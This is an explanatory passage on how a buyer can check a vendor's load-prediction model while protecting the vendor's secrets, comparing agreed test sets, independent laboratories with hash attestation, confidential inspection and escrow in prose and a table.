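The simplest compromise is an agreed test set. B could choose 1,000 combinations of area and hour from the weeks after A finished training, so that A could not have trained on them. B should keep some of them secret until the test, or A might tune the model to them. B would learn little new about the model from the test, because it already receives 1,000 predictions an hour in normal use.

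An independent laboratory can examine the weights and the file as well as the answers, then tell B whether the model passed. Schnurr suggests a similar role for trusted third parties when information is too sensitive to give to the provider. The AI Act does not specifically provide for this, but he thinks a contract could, as long as the provider receives the third party's assurance.

B also needs to know that A delivered the same model the laboratory tested. The laboratory can record a hash of the unencrypted file, and A's loading program can compute it again after decryption. If that program runs in a trusted execution environment, attestation can show B that A hasn't replaced the program with one that always reports the right hash. The laboratory would have to test each new version, which could become expensive if A updated the model every month.

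With inspection under confidentiality, B's own engineers look at the model, perhaps on a computer at A's offices that they can't copy files from. This helps in tracing a difficult fault because they know B's product better than an outside laboratory would. But they can't forget what they have seen, so the contract could bar them from working on B's own load predictor for a year. That would also help B if A later accused it of copying, because B could show that the people who built its predictor had never seen A's model.

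*Escrow* protects B if A goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. A deposits the model with a neutral company, which releases it to B only if an agreed event occurs. The deposit should include the decryption keys, the feature definitions and the training recipe, because the weights alone would not let B keep the predictor up to date. Someone should also rebuild the model from the deposit and check that it gives the expected predictions. Otherwise, B may discover a missing file only after A has closed.

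| Arrangement | What B can learn | Who sees A's secrets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed test set | Whether the model is accurate on chosen cases | Nobody new | Rarely finds hidden functions |
| Independent laboratory | Whether the model and its file pass a detailed examination | The laboratory | Cost, and a new test for each version |
| Inspection under confidentiality | How the parts that A agrees to show work | Selected engineers at B | A can't tell what they later use |
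| Escrow | Nothing until release, then whatever A deposited | The escrow company, unless A encrypts the deposit; B after release | The deposit may be incomplete or out of date |

An agreed test set and an isolated computer are probably enough for the hourly load predictor. A detector of abnormal phones is harder to check against real events, so B has more reason to pay for a laboratory, and A has more reason to insist on one rather than show the model to B's engineers.
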